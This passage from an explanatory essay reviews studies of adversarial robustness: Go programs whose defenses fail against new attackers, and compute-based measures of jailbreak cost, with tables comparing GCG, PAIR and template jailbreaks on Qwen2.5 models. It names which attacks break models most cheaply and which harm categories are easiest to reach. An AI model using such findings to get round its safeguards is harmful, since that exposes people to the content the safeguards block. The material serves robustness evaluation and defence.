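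*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the known attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the program then trained against it. For the third, they trained a program with a different kind of neural network, in case the usual design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. "Search" in the table is the number of continuations the program simulates before each move, and 64 is already enough for superhuman play.

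| Defense | Attack | Program's search | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training computation, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions from the known attack | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Positions from more attacks, five months later | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
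| Different network design | Retrained version of the original attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The last figure is high because the program with the new design had a short training run.)

Every defense failed against a new attacker, and most of the attacks were variations on the ring. A human player recognizes these as the same trick and can easily avoid it. The programs learned to handle each version they trained on but did not learn the general rule. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign had the same weakness.

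The training did help. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games against earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker won just 4% of games when the program searched eight times longer. But the training also weakened the program's play. With equal search, the original KataGo beat the hardened version in 66% of games.

Vague definitions can't explain these failures, because Go has no judge and no dispute about what counts as a loss. Searching for attacks during nine rounds of training didn't prevent them. The narrow, exact tasks that Schwinn and colleagues recommend would show more clearly whether a language-model defense works, but on this evidence they wouldn't make the defense easier to build.

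Go is a harsher test than chat in some ways. A Go program has to make a move in every position, while a chat model can refuse, and no filter can tell from a single move whether it loses the game. The attackers could also query the program's network as often as they liked during training, which a chat company can prevent. Tseng and colleagues still have some hope that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually cover the space of possible attacks, because defending against any fixed attack took little computation compared with finding it. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

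### Attack cost instead of a norm ball

Tseng and colleagues needed a measure of robustness that didn't depend on a bound on the perturbation. One measure they chose was the smallest amount of computation needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the Go program. Nobody can find the true minimum, but every successful attack gives an upper limit. In Go, the minimum for a 50% win rate is also never more than the computation used to train the program, because a copy of the program would win half its games against the original.

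*Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks. Its starting point is that an attack success rate hides effort. If one model gives in on the first try and another on the tenth, both have a success rate of 100% after ten tries. The study counts the arithmetic operations that each try takes, plots the share of broken requests against the average number of operations per request, and reads off the point where half the requests have been broken. These are the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, in trillions of operations:

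| Attack | 0.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Known jailbreak templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

An attacker can choose the method that takes the least effort, so the relevant figure for the larger model is at most 22.8, not 399.7. A developer who reported only the figure for GCG would overstate the model's robustness by a factor of about 18. The easiest method can also depend on the subject. In one model with extra safety training, the effort needed varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. It was highest for harassment and lowest for hacking.

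Most of GCG's 20-fold increase would appear even if the larger model were just as easy to fool, because each pass through it takes about 15 times as many operations. The templates' increase is understated, because the study also counts the operations of a judge with eight billion weights, which is much larger than the small target model and takes the same number of operations whatever the target's size. The success rates after ten tries are simpler to compare. GCG's fell from 99% to 73% on the larger model, and the templates' only from 99% to 94%.

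The study weakened GCG by limiting it to ten steps per request, compared with 500 in its standard form. The results list GCG's cost as infinite for some models, which means only that it didn't break half the requests within ten steps. The study also used no adaptive attacks, which it lists as a limitation.

None of these attacks takes enough computation to deter anyone. A full run of PAIR or the templates on 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on one processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. For current commercial systems, the scarce resource is skilled human time, which a count of operations leaves out. An attacker can also spread that time over many uses. If an expert needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak and people use it a thousand times, each use takes about 25 seconds of expert time.

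Boreiko and colleagues describe another problem, which they call "obfuscated security". They could have based their text limit on the target model's own perplexity instead of a table of counts, but attackers would then have had to run the full model on every candidate prompt, making attacks much slower. The model might have looked more robust only because researchers could make fewer attempts. Obfuscated gradients had misled image researchers in a similar way, and Jain and colleagues' hopes for simple filters in 2023 also rested partly on how much computation text attacks then took.

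The work needed to break a defense is still a reasonable measure of its security. Cryptographers measure their systems this way, and a provider that monitors its users benefits from every extra hour an attacker has to spend. But the work needed for a jailbreak drops whenever someone finds a better method. A norm ball of 8/255 is the same in 2026 as it was in 2018, so researchers can compare image defenses across those years. A published estimate of the work needed for a jailbreak has to include a date and a list of the attacks tried, and developers have to measure it again when a new kind of attack appears.
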